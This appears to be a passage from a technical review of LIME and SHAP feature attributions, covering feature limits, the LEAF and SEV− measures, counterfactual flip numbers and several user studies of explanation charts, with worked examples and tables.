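LIME's regression doesn't require the scores to add up to a particular total. Because LIME samples each feature separately, leaving out some features barely changes the coefficients of the others, so loan amount in the first example kept its score of 0.36 when the limit fell to one feature.

In the model with 20 equal contributions, LIME keeps ten features with scores of about 0.05 each, which add up to 0.5. The regression's constant absorbs the average effect of the omitted features. If each feature is on in half of the copies by weight, the constant is 0.25 above the output with everything off. The surrogate then predicts 0.75 for the input, although the model's output is 1.

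| Explanation of 20 equal contributions | Score of each feature shown | Sum of scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 Shapley values | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| KernelSHAP with a limit of ten | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| LIME with a limit of ten | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Ten Shapley values from the full list | 0.05 | 0.5 |

LIME's error is easier to detect than KernelSHAP's because LIME's software returns the R² of the surrogate's fit and the surrogate's prediction for the input, which the user can compare with the model's output. The total of KernelSHAP's scores matches the output exactly, so checking it won't reveal that the individual scores are too high.

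### Shortening a chart

A program can also calculate every score but show only some of them in a chart. This leaves the scores unchanged, so the user can go back to the full list.

LIME's Python software for images has a limit of 100,000 patches, far more than it normally divides an image into, so it scores every patch. The function that draws the explanation then shows five patches by default, and only those that count in favour of the label. The corresponding function in R's lime package uses a minimum score of 0.02 instead of a fixed number, so the number shown depends on the image.

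SHAP's beeswarm chart, which shows the scores for many predictions at once, can sum the scores of the features it omits and show the total in one row. This row helps readers see how much the chart leaves out. Since version 0.47.0, users have been able to remove the row, and readers might then assume that the chart shows every feature that mattered.

### How well short explanations match the model

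LEAF is a set of tests for LIME, SHAP and similar methods, which *To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduced in 2021. One of the tests, local concordance, measures how closely an explanation limited to $K$ features reproduces the model's output for the input:

$$\text{local concordance}=\max\bigl(0,\,1-|f(x)-g_K(x)|\bigr)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output and $g_K(x)$ is the output of the shortened explanation. A perfect match scores 1.

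The LEAF paper gives the example of a random forest that uses ten features, including personality traits, to predict whether someone is a frequent caffeine user. For one person, the forest's output was 0.72. With only SHAP's four largest scores kept, the explanation added up to 0.67. Its local concordance was about 0.95, while LIME's was 0.78 on average with the same four-feature limit.

LIME did better than SHAP on another test, local fidelity, scoring 0.76 to SHAP's 0.38. The test compares the explanation's predictions with the model's on slightly altered copies of the input. The LEAF paper acknowledges that this test may favour LIME, because LIME fits its coefficients to such copies.

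They then tested explanations of six kinds of model on the same data, using 100 people and three feature limits. SHAP's local concordance rose with the number of features for every kind of model. LIME's stayed low for nearest-neighbour models, neural networks and support vector machines, even at the highest limit. This suggests that LIME's linear surrogate fit these models poorly.

SHAP's advantage depended partly on the small number of features. With ten features, it could query the model on every possible copy, so it gave the same explanation each time. On datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, it had to sample the copies, and its explanations became less stable and had limited local concordance. The LEAF paper concludes that SHAP is not more stable than LIME in general.

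LEAF's developers calculated all of SHAP's scores and then removed the smallest, so these results don't describe KernelSHAP's current default. That removal is why 0.05 was missing from the caffeine example. If KernelSHAP had applied the limit inside the regression and kept the same four features, each score would have risen by 0.0125 and the total would have been exactly 0.72. This would have made local concordance perfect but moved the four scores further from the Shapley values.

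A shortened explanation can also have high local concordance yet give a different class from the model. If the model outputs 0.52 and the explanation adds up to 0.47, local concordance is 0.95, but the two values fall on opposite sides of a 0.5 threshold. LEAF's developers warn that the selected features may not be enough to reproduce the model's class.

Their prescriptivity test is closer to what a rejected applicant might want to know. They use the shortened explanation to calculate the smallest change that should bring the model's output to the threshold, then make that change and check how close the output comes. In one example, a neural network gave a fictional 49-year-old smoker a heart risk of 0.81. Changing three features based on SHAP's explanation, including lowering systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, reduced the output to about 0.49.

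The LEAF paper uses that example because the explanation worked well. On the caffeine data, SHAP's explanations were good guides for linear and logistic models even with a low feature limit, while LIME's needed more features. For nearest-neighbour models, neural networks and support vector machines, both methods were poor guides at every limit tested.

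## How many features must change before the decision changes

LEAF's prescriptivity test concerns how far features must move to change a decision, while SEV− counts how many must move. Sun and colleagues found that going through features in order of their LIME or SHAP scores takes many more changes than SEV−, and they conclude that the scores don't give sparse explanations.

### The smallest number of changes

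Let $f$ give the model's class, 1 for a positive prediction and 0 for a negative one. If $C$ is the set of features that move from the applicant's values $x$ to the reference values $x'$, and $\bar C$ is the set of features that stay as they are, then

$$\text{SEV}^-(x)=\min\bigl\{|C| : f(x'_C,\,x_{\bar C})=0\bigr\}$$

A program can find this number by trying each feature alone, then every pair, then every triple, and so on, stopping at the first set that turns the prediction negative. The search is quick when the number is small. For a model with 23 features, it takes at most 23 queries to find an SEV− of 1, but 2,047 to rule out all sets of up to three features and 145,498 to rule out all sets of up to six. On FICO's home-loan data, the median search took 0.16 seconds and the longest took 69 seconds, even with a limit of six features.

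Sun and colleagues use the mean of each continuous feature and the most common value of each categorical one as the reference point, which must get a negative prediction. Many other methods look for the nearest input with a different prediction, and this can produce odd advice. To lower the predicted risk for one defendant in the COMPAS data, the DiCE method raised the number of juvenile crimes from 1 to 5, while SEV− lowered the number of earlier crimes from 2 to 1.

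The table shows averages over the positive predictions that boosted trees made on held-out data. It also includes a count in the other direction, SEV+, which is the smallest number of features that must change from the reference values to the person's values to produce a positive prediction.

| Data | Positive prediction | Input columns | Mean SEV− | Mean SEV+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Will reoffend within two years | 7 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
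| Adult (US census) | Earns over $50,000 | 107 | 1.21 | 2.66 |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care) | Will die in hospital | 14 | 1.19 | 5.26 |
| FICO | Will fall 90 days behind on payments | 23 | 3.58 | 1.00 |

SEV− is never below 1, so a mean of 1.13 implies that changing a single feature would reverse at least 87 per cent of the positive predictions on COMPAS. The same reasoning gives minimums of 81 per cent for MIMIC-III and 79 per cent for Adult.

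These averages also depend on how close the reference point is to the threshold. Suppose a model adds one point for each of five risk factors, a typical person has none of them, and we want to explain the prediction for someone who has all five. If the threshold is five points, the typical person needs all five factors to get a positive prediction, and removing any one factor from the other person reverses theirs. If the threshold is one point, adding a single factor is enough to produce a positive prediction, and reversing the other person's prediction requires removing all five. MIMIC-III looks like the first case and FICO like the second. The typical FICO borrower may already be close to the threshold, since a single value from a high-risk applicant's file is enough to make that borrower high-risk.

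### Working down the list of scores

Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) introduced LIME-C and SHAP-C in *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*. These procedures use LIME and SHAP scores, respectively, to choose which features to change. Each procedure scores all the features and sorts them from highest to lowest. It sets the top feature to its reference value and queries the model. If the class stays the same, it also sets the second feature to its reference value, then the third, and so on until the class flips. The number of features changed by then is the flip number.

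Ramon and colleagues sort features by signed score, so those that count against the positive class come last, and the procedure stops before reaching them. Changing such a feature would usually make the prediction more positive.

Sun and colleagues applied LIME-C and SHAP-C to a boosted-tree model of the COMPAS data with seven features: sex, age, the number of earlier crimes, three counts of juvenile offences and whether the current charge is a felony. On average, the two procedures flipped about half of the features, compared with a mean SEV− of 1.13. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison on other datasets and reported that some attribution-based explanations needed more than five features.

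### Possible causes of the gap

SEV− is a minimum over all possible feature sets, so no ordering can have a lower flip number with the same reference point. LIME-C and SHAP-C could only match or exceed SEV−, so only the size of the gap is informative.

The gap on COMPAS is surprisingly large. If one of seven features can reverse a decision and the other six have no effect, changing features in random order reverses it after four changes on average. A flip number of about half the features is hardly better than random order.

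For a model without interactions, changing features from the highest score down is the best possible strategy, as in Chen and colleagues' LendingClub test, because each change removes exactly that feature's contribution. No set of $k$ changes can remove more than the sum of the $k$ largest contributions, which is what this procedure removes, so the flip number equals SEV−. The same holds if the model converts an additive score into a probability, because exact Shapley values for the probability rank the features in the same order as their contributions to the score.

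A gap must therefore come from interactions between features, a different reference point, how the features are sorted, or errors in the scores. Sampling errors can't explain SHAP-C's result on COMPAS, because seven features allow only 128 altered copies. The software's default limit of ten features has no effect either, because the model has only seven.

The reference points quite likely differ. Sun and colleagues set a binary feature to its more common value, whereas SHAP usually averages over background rows or training counts. Suppose a linear risk score with no interactions adds 1 point for a felony charge, and 40 per cent of defendants have one. A defendant with a felony charge gets a SHAP score of 0.6 for it, but switching to the more common value lowers the risk score by 1. If the defendant's age adds 0.8 compared with the average age, SHAP ranks age first. If the risk score has to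 fall by 0.9 to change the decision, changing age isn't enough, so the flip number is 2. Changing the charge alone would be enough, so SEV− is 1.

The flip number could also depend on how the features are sorted. Sun and colleagues describe the order as most important to least important, and people often rank importance by absolute size. Suppose the reference output is 0.3, the threshold is 0.5, and three features contribute −0.30, 0.28 and 0.27, for an output of 0.55. If we sort by absolute size, the first change raises the output to 0.85, the second lowers it to 0.57 and the third lowers it to 0.30, so the flip number is 3. If we sort by signed score, the first change lowers the output to 0.27, so the flip number is 1.

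Rerunning SHAP-C with signed scores and with Sun and colleagues' reference point as the only background row could separate these causes. Any gap remaining on COMPAS would come from interactions.

### An interaction that puts the wrong feature first

Interactions between features can produce a gap even with exact Shapley values, a shared reference point and signed sorting. Suppose a model has three features, a, b and c, and a threshold of 0.5. The table gives its output when some features keep the applicant's values and the rest take their reference values.

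| Features that keep the applicant's values | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Negative |
| a | 0.45 | Negative |
| b | 0 | Negative |
| c | 0 | Negative |
| a and b | 0.45 | Negative |
| a and c | 0.60 | Positive |
| b and c | 0.60 | Positive |
| a, b and c | 0.60 | Positive |

The Shapley value of a is

$$\phi_a=\tfrac13(0.45-0)+\tfrac16(0.45-0)+\tfrac16(0.60-0)+\tfrac13(0.60-0.60)=0.325$$

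and the same calculation gives 0.1 for b and 0.175 for c.

Feature a has the highest score because it adds a lot when b or c is missing. It adds nothing when both are present, so setting it to its reference value leaves the output at 0.60. Feature c has the next-highest score, and changing it as well lowers the output to 0, so the flip number is 2. Changing c alone lowers the output to 0.45, so SEV− is 1.

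We can remove unnecessary changes by restoring each changed feature to its original value, one at a time, and leaving it restored if the decision doesn't change back. Here the prediction stays negative when we restore a, so changing c was enough. This check takes one extra query for each feature in the set. It doesn't always find the smallest set, because a different set that works may have fewer features, even if every remaining change in this one is necessary.

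We could also score the decision instead of the output. If we replace every output with 1 when it reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, the Shapley values become 1/6 for a, 1/6 for b and 2/3 for c, so c comes first. But these scores don't show how many features must change. The loan applicant with three risk factors has the same scores, with loan amount in place of c. Changing c alone reverses the decision, while the loan applicant's SEV− is 2.

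### Important features that don't affect the decision

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, distinguish between explaining a model's output and explaining the decision an organisation bases on it. They explain a decision by listing sets of features that would reverse it if changed to their reference values, and they exclude any set that would still reverse it with fewer features. SEV− is the size of the smallest such set.

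In their first example, three features all equal 1, the reference values are 0, and the decision is positive if the following score is at least 1:

$$A_1+A_2+10A_1A_3+10A_2A_3$$

The Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. The third feature has the highest value but never affects the decision. It adds to the score only when one of the other two is present, and either of those alone is enough for a positive decision. Someone who changed features in order from highest Shapley value to lowest would have to change all three before the decision flipped, although changing only the first and second features would be enough. Sun and colleagues say that their COMPAS result agrees with this observation.

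Scoring the decision itself gives the third feature a Shapley value of zero, which is correct here. But in another of the paper's examples, the third feature has a Shapley value of zero even though changing it alone would reverse the decision. Adding this feature changes the decision from negative to positive in two of the six possible orders, from positive to negative in two others, and not at all in the remaining two, so the effects cancel out.

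Fernández-Loría and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on real LendingClub loans, using 12 features to estimate the probability of default. They simulated a lender that refuses applicants whose estimated probability is above 23 per cent. SHAP gives loan amount the highest score for all four refused applicants they discuss. One of them asked for $28,000, and lowering that to the average amount would be enough for approval. Raising this applicant's income to the average would also work if one of four other features, such as credit history, changed too. Another applicant has 15 such sets of changes, and the two applicants share only one set, which contains just the loan amount.

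For the second applicant, they also calculated what happens if only loan amount and income can change. Changing either one is enough to change the decision, and SHAP gives each a score of 0.5. If the lender's threshold is 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant has to change both, but SHAP still gives each a score of 0.5.

This case supports a narrower criticism than the COMPAS comparison does. A logistic regression adds up the features' contributions to the log-odds, so changing features in descending order of their exact signed scores, computed with the same reference point, would find a smallest set that changes the decision for each of these loans. An applicant who followed that order would make no unnecessary changes, but couldn't tell from the scores when to stop.

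### Better results on behaviour and text

Ramon and colleagues found that LIME-C and SHAP-C needed to change few features to alter a decision when tested on data about what people watch, buy and write. Their 13 datasets have thousands of features, such as whether someone has watched a particular film, but each person has only a small share of them. Changing a feature means setting it to zero, as if the person had never watched the film.

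One study compared LIME-C and SHAP-C with a best-first search, which queries the model to find the change that lowers the model's score the most, then looks for the next change to add. It also tested changing features at random, skipping any change that didn't lower the score. These are the median flip numbers for five of the datasets with nonlinear models.

| Data | Average features present | Best-first search | LIME-C | SHAP-C | Random |
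|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo film ratings | 25 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Newsgroup posts | 63 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Facebook Likes | 85 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.4 | 9.5 |
| MovieLens 1m | 153 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| LibimSeTi dating site | 227 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

The medians cover only the cases that best-first search, LIME-C and SHAP-C all solved. Across the nonlinear models, LIME-C found a set of at most 30 features in an average of 93 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent for SHAP-C and 89 per cent for best-first search.

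Best-first search had trouble when no single change affected the score, because it then had to pick a feature at random. This happens with the loan applicant who has three risk factors. Shapley values are more useful here because they rank loan amount first, and changing features in ranked order reverses the decision after two changes, the fewest possible.

These tests came close to the conditions under which changing features from the highest score down is optimal. The scores and the changes both used zero as the reference value, and LIME-C and SHAP-C sorted features by signed score. For linear models, best-first search always finds a smallest set, and LIME-C had the same median flip number as that search on 12 of the 13 datasets. Ramon and colleagues didn't calculate the true minimum for the nonlinear models, so some of those explanations may have been longer than necessary.

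SHAP-C failed on a quarter of the cases in a nonlinear model of fraud because every feature in those cases scored zero. Ramon and colleagues suspect the random sampling, since using 7,000 copies instead of 5,000 raised the success rate to as much as 100 per cent. SHAP's old feature-selection rule may also have contributed. Its cutoff was 20 per cent of the possible feature combinations, and for a case with 15 features, 5,000 copies fall below that and 7,000 exceed it.

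### What SEV− leaves out

SEV− explanations depend heavily on the reference point. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show this by replacing the average applicant with one more similar to the refused applicant. They predicted each of the refused applicant's features from the others, using data on applicants the lender would approve. The applicant who wanted $28,000 was asking for $16,122 more than average, but only $123 more than expected for someone similar. Lowering the loan amount to its expected value no longer reversed the decision, and the only remaining explanation was an income $32,568 lower than expected. SEV− was 1 with both reference points, but for different features.

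Setting features to reference values can also create unrealistic applicants. The LendingClub data contain both ends of each person's credit-score range. With averages as the reference, one explanation for the same applicant raises the lower end by 16 points but leaves the upper end unchanged, although the two normally move together.

In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun and colleagues give the example of a 21-year-old whose credit history would have to grow from 3 years to 15, which would mean having had credit since the age of six. They propose several remedies:

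- Group the people with negative predictions into clusters and use the centre of the nearest cluster as the reference point. This makes the changes smaller but can increase their number, because a closer reference point is often nearer the decision boundary. On some datasets, including COMPAS, it reduced both.
- Move the reference point slightly, one feature at a time, in whichever direction lowers the model's output. For one FICO applicant, this cut the number of changes from three to two.
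- Keep changing features after the prediction has flipped, until the altered applicant resembles enough real people with negative predictions. This makes the explanation more realistic but longer.
- For a decision tree, treat every leaf with a negative prediction as a possible reference point and choose the one that requires the fewest changes.

The last remedy gives very low counts partly because of how trees work. If a positive leaf shares its final split with another leaf, the other leaf must be negative, since otherwise the split would serve no purpose. Changing one feature is then always enough, and any value on the other side of the split changes the decision. The count no longer compares the applicant with a typical person, which was the original reason for using a reference point.

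Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to decide when an altered applicant is realistic enough. They also point out that some features cause others, so changing one alone may be impossible. Accounting for this requires knowing the causal relationships among the features.

Even a realistic value may be unattainable for the person. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a man who receives a heart-attack warning that the system wouldn't have issued for a woman. The explanation that he is a man is true and short, but he can't act on it. Their method lets users assign a penalty to each change, so the search can prefer several changes in daily habits to one impossible change.

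Sun and colleagues instead let users rule out some changes. When they ruled out changes to age and sex in a linear COMPAS model, no set of changes to the other features could reverse 34 per cent of the positive predictions. The mean number of features that had to change rose from 1.25 to 3.20, but they count each irreversible prediction as using all seven of the model's features. Without those predictions, the mean works out at about 1.2, so most people with positive predictions could still get a short explanation.

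They also train models to have a low SEV− by penalizing them when no single change would reverse a prediction. On FICO, this reduced the mean SEV− for boosted trees from 3.58 to 1.84, but the AUC on test data fell from 0.80 to 0.75. They say the method causes no significant loss of performance, but this drop is about three times the gap that Selbæk and Hammer found between black-box and additive models.

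A prediction can have a low SEV− and still depend on many features. Suppose a model starts from a reference output of 0.03 and adds 0.04 for each of 12 features, for a total of 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, changing any one feature reverses the prediction, so SEV− is 1. All 12 features contributed equally, and SHAP correctly gives them equal scores. An explanation that named only one feature would identify a change that reverses the decision, but it would omit 11 others that mattered just as much.

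## Studies of people using these explanations

A rejected applicant learns something different from twelve equal scores than from a single change that would reverse the decision, but only if the applicant understands what the scores mean. To find out whether unfaithful attributions mislead people, researchers would have to give some people faithful explanations of a model and others unfaithful ones, then compare their decisions. To test the effect of length, they would have to show some people four features and others twelve. Studies of LIME and SHAP users have more often asked people to read a chart, rate it or choose between two of them. These tasks measure whether people understand or like an explanation, but not whether it is faithful to the model.

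### Reading the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues came close to comparing faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. They first watched 11 people at a large technology company explore a model that predicted income from US census data. Five had SHAP charts of boosted trees, and the other six had charts of a GAM, whose curves can be plotted exactly.

The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by changing the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions jump at 38. Only four participants found this suspicious. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six issues the researchers were looking for, though they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

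One participant with the GAM charts saw the jump at 38, didn't know the reason for it and decided that it made sense. The chart was faithful to the model, but the participant still missed the bad data behind the jump. An unfaithful chart that got the height of the jump wrong could still have led a more suspicious person to the bad data.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists about the same data, models and tools. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The rearranged charts lowered people's confidence in the model, but had no significant effect on their confidence in the explanations or their willingness to deploy the model. About two thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying it. With only about 50 people in each of the four groups, the survey could have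 missed small effects, but many people accepted explanations that were badly wrong.

In total, 5.6 per cent of participants could accurately describe what the scores in a single-prediction chart represented, and 55 per cent did not understand them at all. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users, but the two groups had different models and chart designs, so this doesn't show that more faithful scores are easier to read. People's confidence in their understanding correlated with their accuracy at 0.49, so self-reports partly indicate whether people can read a chart.

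### Predicting what the model will do

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could use explanations to predict a model's output. The 46 participants had a background in data science or machine learning; 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations. The model was a small neural network that used five features to classify Boston homes as low, medium or high in price. The researchers hid the feature names because people in a trial run had relied on what they already knew about topics such as crime rates.

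Participants studied explanations of three predictions, then predicted the model's class for two new homes. The model misclassified both, so a participant who answered with the true price class would be wrong. Participants later saw explanations of other misclassified homes and of homes near the boundary between classes, then predicted the model's class for the same two homes again.

| Predictions of the model's class | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" |
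|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, first attempt | 15 | 20 | 9 |
| SHAP, second attempt | 23 | 17 | 4 |
| LIME, first attempt | 20 | 23 | 5 |
| LIME, second attempt | 31 | 15 | 2 |

On the first attempt, 34 per cent of SHAP users' answers and 42 per cent of LIME users' answers were correct, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three classes. On the second attempt, these figures rose to 52 and 65 per cent. Jalali and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra examples, but nobody repeated the task without them, so practice may explain part of it. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether LIME or SHAP helped.

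Participants were poor judges of how well they did. In an earlier task about two other homes, 15 of the 20 people asked said the second home was easier, but none of those 15 answered its questions correctly. SHAP's charts also confused people because their scales varied. A feature with a tiny score could have a long bar if all the other scores were tiny too, and some people mistook it for an important feature. This misreading can happen even when the scores are exactly right.

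### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Most compared the methods' top five to ten features by which ones appeared, their order and their signs. All but one thought that the sizes of scores could not be compared across methods.

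The researchers turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Four of them look only at the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of top features that two explanations $A$ and $B$ have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(A)\cap\text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and sign. The last two measures compare the order of features the user chooses. One uses rank correlation, and the other uses the share of feature pairs in the same order.

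These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance. For the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and two random lists have an average feature agreement of 0.71, just below the 0.75 that the researchers treat as acceptable. Rank agreement, however, is very strict. If one method orders five features A, B, C, D, E and another orders them E, A, B, C, D, rank agreement is zero, even though the methods disagree only about where E belongs.

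The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. The methods disagreed more about a classifier of news articles than about models of tabular data. For the top 11 words in each article, about a quarter of an average text, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more on photographs, where both scored the same image patches. They shared 95 per cent of their top features, and their rank correlation was 0.90. The gradient methods scored single pixels of the photographs and disagreed strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.001 for one pair.

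Two methods can give the same feature opposite signs and both be correct. In the earlier linear model, a credit score falls by 2 points for each missed payment, and the average applicant has missed one. For an applicant who has missed none, the gradient is −2 because one more missed payment would lower the score by 2 points, and the SHAP score is +2 because the applicant has missed one fewer payment than average. One of the data scientists interviewed had seen opposite signs for a bankruptcy feature in a loan denial, and thought the model's prediction could be trusted under one explanation but not the other.

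In a second study, 25 people, 12 of them from the original interviews, compared pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on COMPAS data. The researchers had picked pairs that disagreed strongly. When participants saw a disagreement that involved KernelSHAP, they chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the time, while the least popular method got 7 per cent. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

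- They preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer (33 per cent).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32 per cent).
- They considered LIME and SHAP the right tools for tabular data (23 per cent).

Choosing the explanation that matches intuition favours plausibility over faithfulness, because it would mean rejecting a faithful explanation of a model that relies on something absurd.

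Fourteen participants said they came across such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb to resolve the disagreements, five had no clear method, and two used a measure such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups as 86 per cent of respondents, which is only 12 people. They recruited through mailing lists on explainable machine learning, so other data scientists may be less likely to compare methods. The study shows how people choose between explanations, but it can't show how often they choose badly because the choices had no correct answer.

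### Do sparser explanations help analysts?

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, measured decisions directly by asking 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, to judge whether cases were risky. They collected 3,735 reviews. The cases came from four public datasets on health, credit and income, and one private dataset of card payments. Participants reviewed some cases without any explanation and others with explanations from eight versions of SHAP, which differed in how they filled in absent features. They also rated their confidence and said whether each explanation was clear.

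The researchers measured sparsity by dividing the sum of the absolute scores by the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\frac{\lVert\phi\rVert_1}{\lVert\phi\rVert_2}=\frac{\sum_i|\phi_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i\phi_i^2}}$$

The ratio is 1 if a single feature gets all the credit and $\sqrt{k}$ if $k$ features share it equally, so lower values mean sparser scores. For the loan applicant with scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the ratio is $\sqrt2$, the same as for two equal scores.

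The table gives each version's average sparsity rank, where lower is sparser. The other columns are odds ratios from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between cases and people. Accuracy and confidence are relative to having no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| Source of absent values | Sparsity rank | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
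| Zeros | 3.97 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Averages | 4.39 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform random values | 5.25 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Background rows (interventional) | 4.40 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Background values, one feature at a time | 4.98 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Rows similar on known features (conditional) | 5.68 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Altered inputs with a different prediction | 5.17 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
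| Rows with chosen model outputs | 2.15 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy or shortened the typical review. The sparsest version came first on a common benchmark that adds features back in order of their scores and measures how quickly the model's confidence recovers, but people called it confusing more often than average. Filling in zeros did best on the matching benchmark for removing features, but had the worst clarity.

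These results are evidence against using benchmark scores to predict what people will find helpful. They provide little evidence about whether shorter explanations help, because people always saw four bars, one for each of the features with the largest scores. Sparser scores only put more of the total in those four bars.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also report that sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. Their ratio rises as scores become less sparse, so a negative coefficient supports that reading only if they reversed the ratio first. The averages in the table show no clear pattern, since the least sparse version raised confidence the most and the second least sparse raised it the least.

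Kaur and colleagues cite earlier work on the length of explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could predict a model's output more easily when it had few features, but were no more or less willing to follow its predictions. Lage and colleagues found that longer explanations overload people. Both findings favour brevity, but neither shows that a short explanation of a complicated model is faithful.

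The audit found no effect of explanations on accuracy, but explanations could still affect it. For the version with the highest accuracy, the 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people judged 80 per cent of cases correctly without explanations, their accuracy with them could be from about 77 to 87 per cent.

The researchers warn of automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, because several versions raised confidence without improving accuracy. That is concerning, but showing automation bias would require evidence that people followed the model's mistakes more often when they saw an explanation.

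Faithfulness to the model didn't seem to drive confidence either. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate the scores quickly, and checked the estimates against KernelSHAP run with many samples. The top feature matched KernelSHAP's 63 and 53 per cent of the time for the two versions that raised confidence most, and at least 80 per cent of the time for the other six.

### Mistaking scores for facts about the data

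Readers can also understand a chart but mistake what it describes. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 63 of them, or 42 per cent, clearly treated the scores as facts about the data instead of the model, and that another 15 per cent used ambiguous wording. One paper, for example, took SHAP scores to show what actually satisfies hotel guests and advised managers to plan their services accordingly. Leading journals had published 76 per cent of the 63 papers and 73 per cent of all 150, so a journal's standing made little difference.

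The papers mostly used the scores to decide whether a feature raises or lowers an outcome, to rank features, or to pick out the few most important ones. Ragodos and colleagues tested all three uses on simulated loan applications with ten features. They had written the approval rule, so they knew each feature's true effect. They trained a neural network on the data and explained its predictions for 100 applicants. SHAP was no better than random numbers at finding the signs of the effects or ranking the features. LIME did better than SHAP on all three tests.

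They also generated 100 datasets with linear rules and independent features. With more than 20 features, SHAP generally got the sign right less than half the time, and LIME was right only about half the time.

The test shows that the business papers were misreading SHAP scores, but it can't show that the scores misdescribed the model. As in the missed-payments example, SHAP scores for a linear model change sign at the feature's average, so even exact scores would match the sign of the true effect for only about half of all applicants, no more than random numbers would. When the researchers divided each score by the feature's distance from its average, the rank correlation with the true effects rose from about zero to about 0.6.

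The remaining errors came partly from the neural network. The scores matched the true effects better when the network was more accurate, but they weren't fully reliable even at an AUC of 0.99. Correlated features caused further errors. In the simulation, being married made an applicant more likely to have a cosigner, and both improved the chance of approval. With that link in the data, SHAP and LIME almost never gave marriage the right sign. A network can predict approvals well even if it has learned the wrong effect for marriage, and an explanation faithful to that network would show the same wrong effect.

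Ragodos and colleagues tried several remedies, such as averaging LIME's scores over many runs and explaining simpler networks. Averaging SHAP's scores with LIME's didn't work. On real home-loan data, they took the coefficients of a published regression as the true effects. Their combined remedies for SHAP, which included dividing by the distance from the average, improved the signs of its scores for all but two features. They still advise business researchers to use the scores only to suggest hypotheses, and to test those hypotheses by other means.
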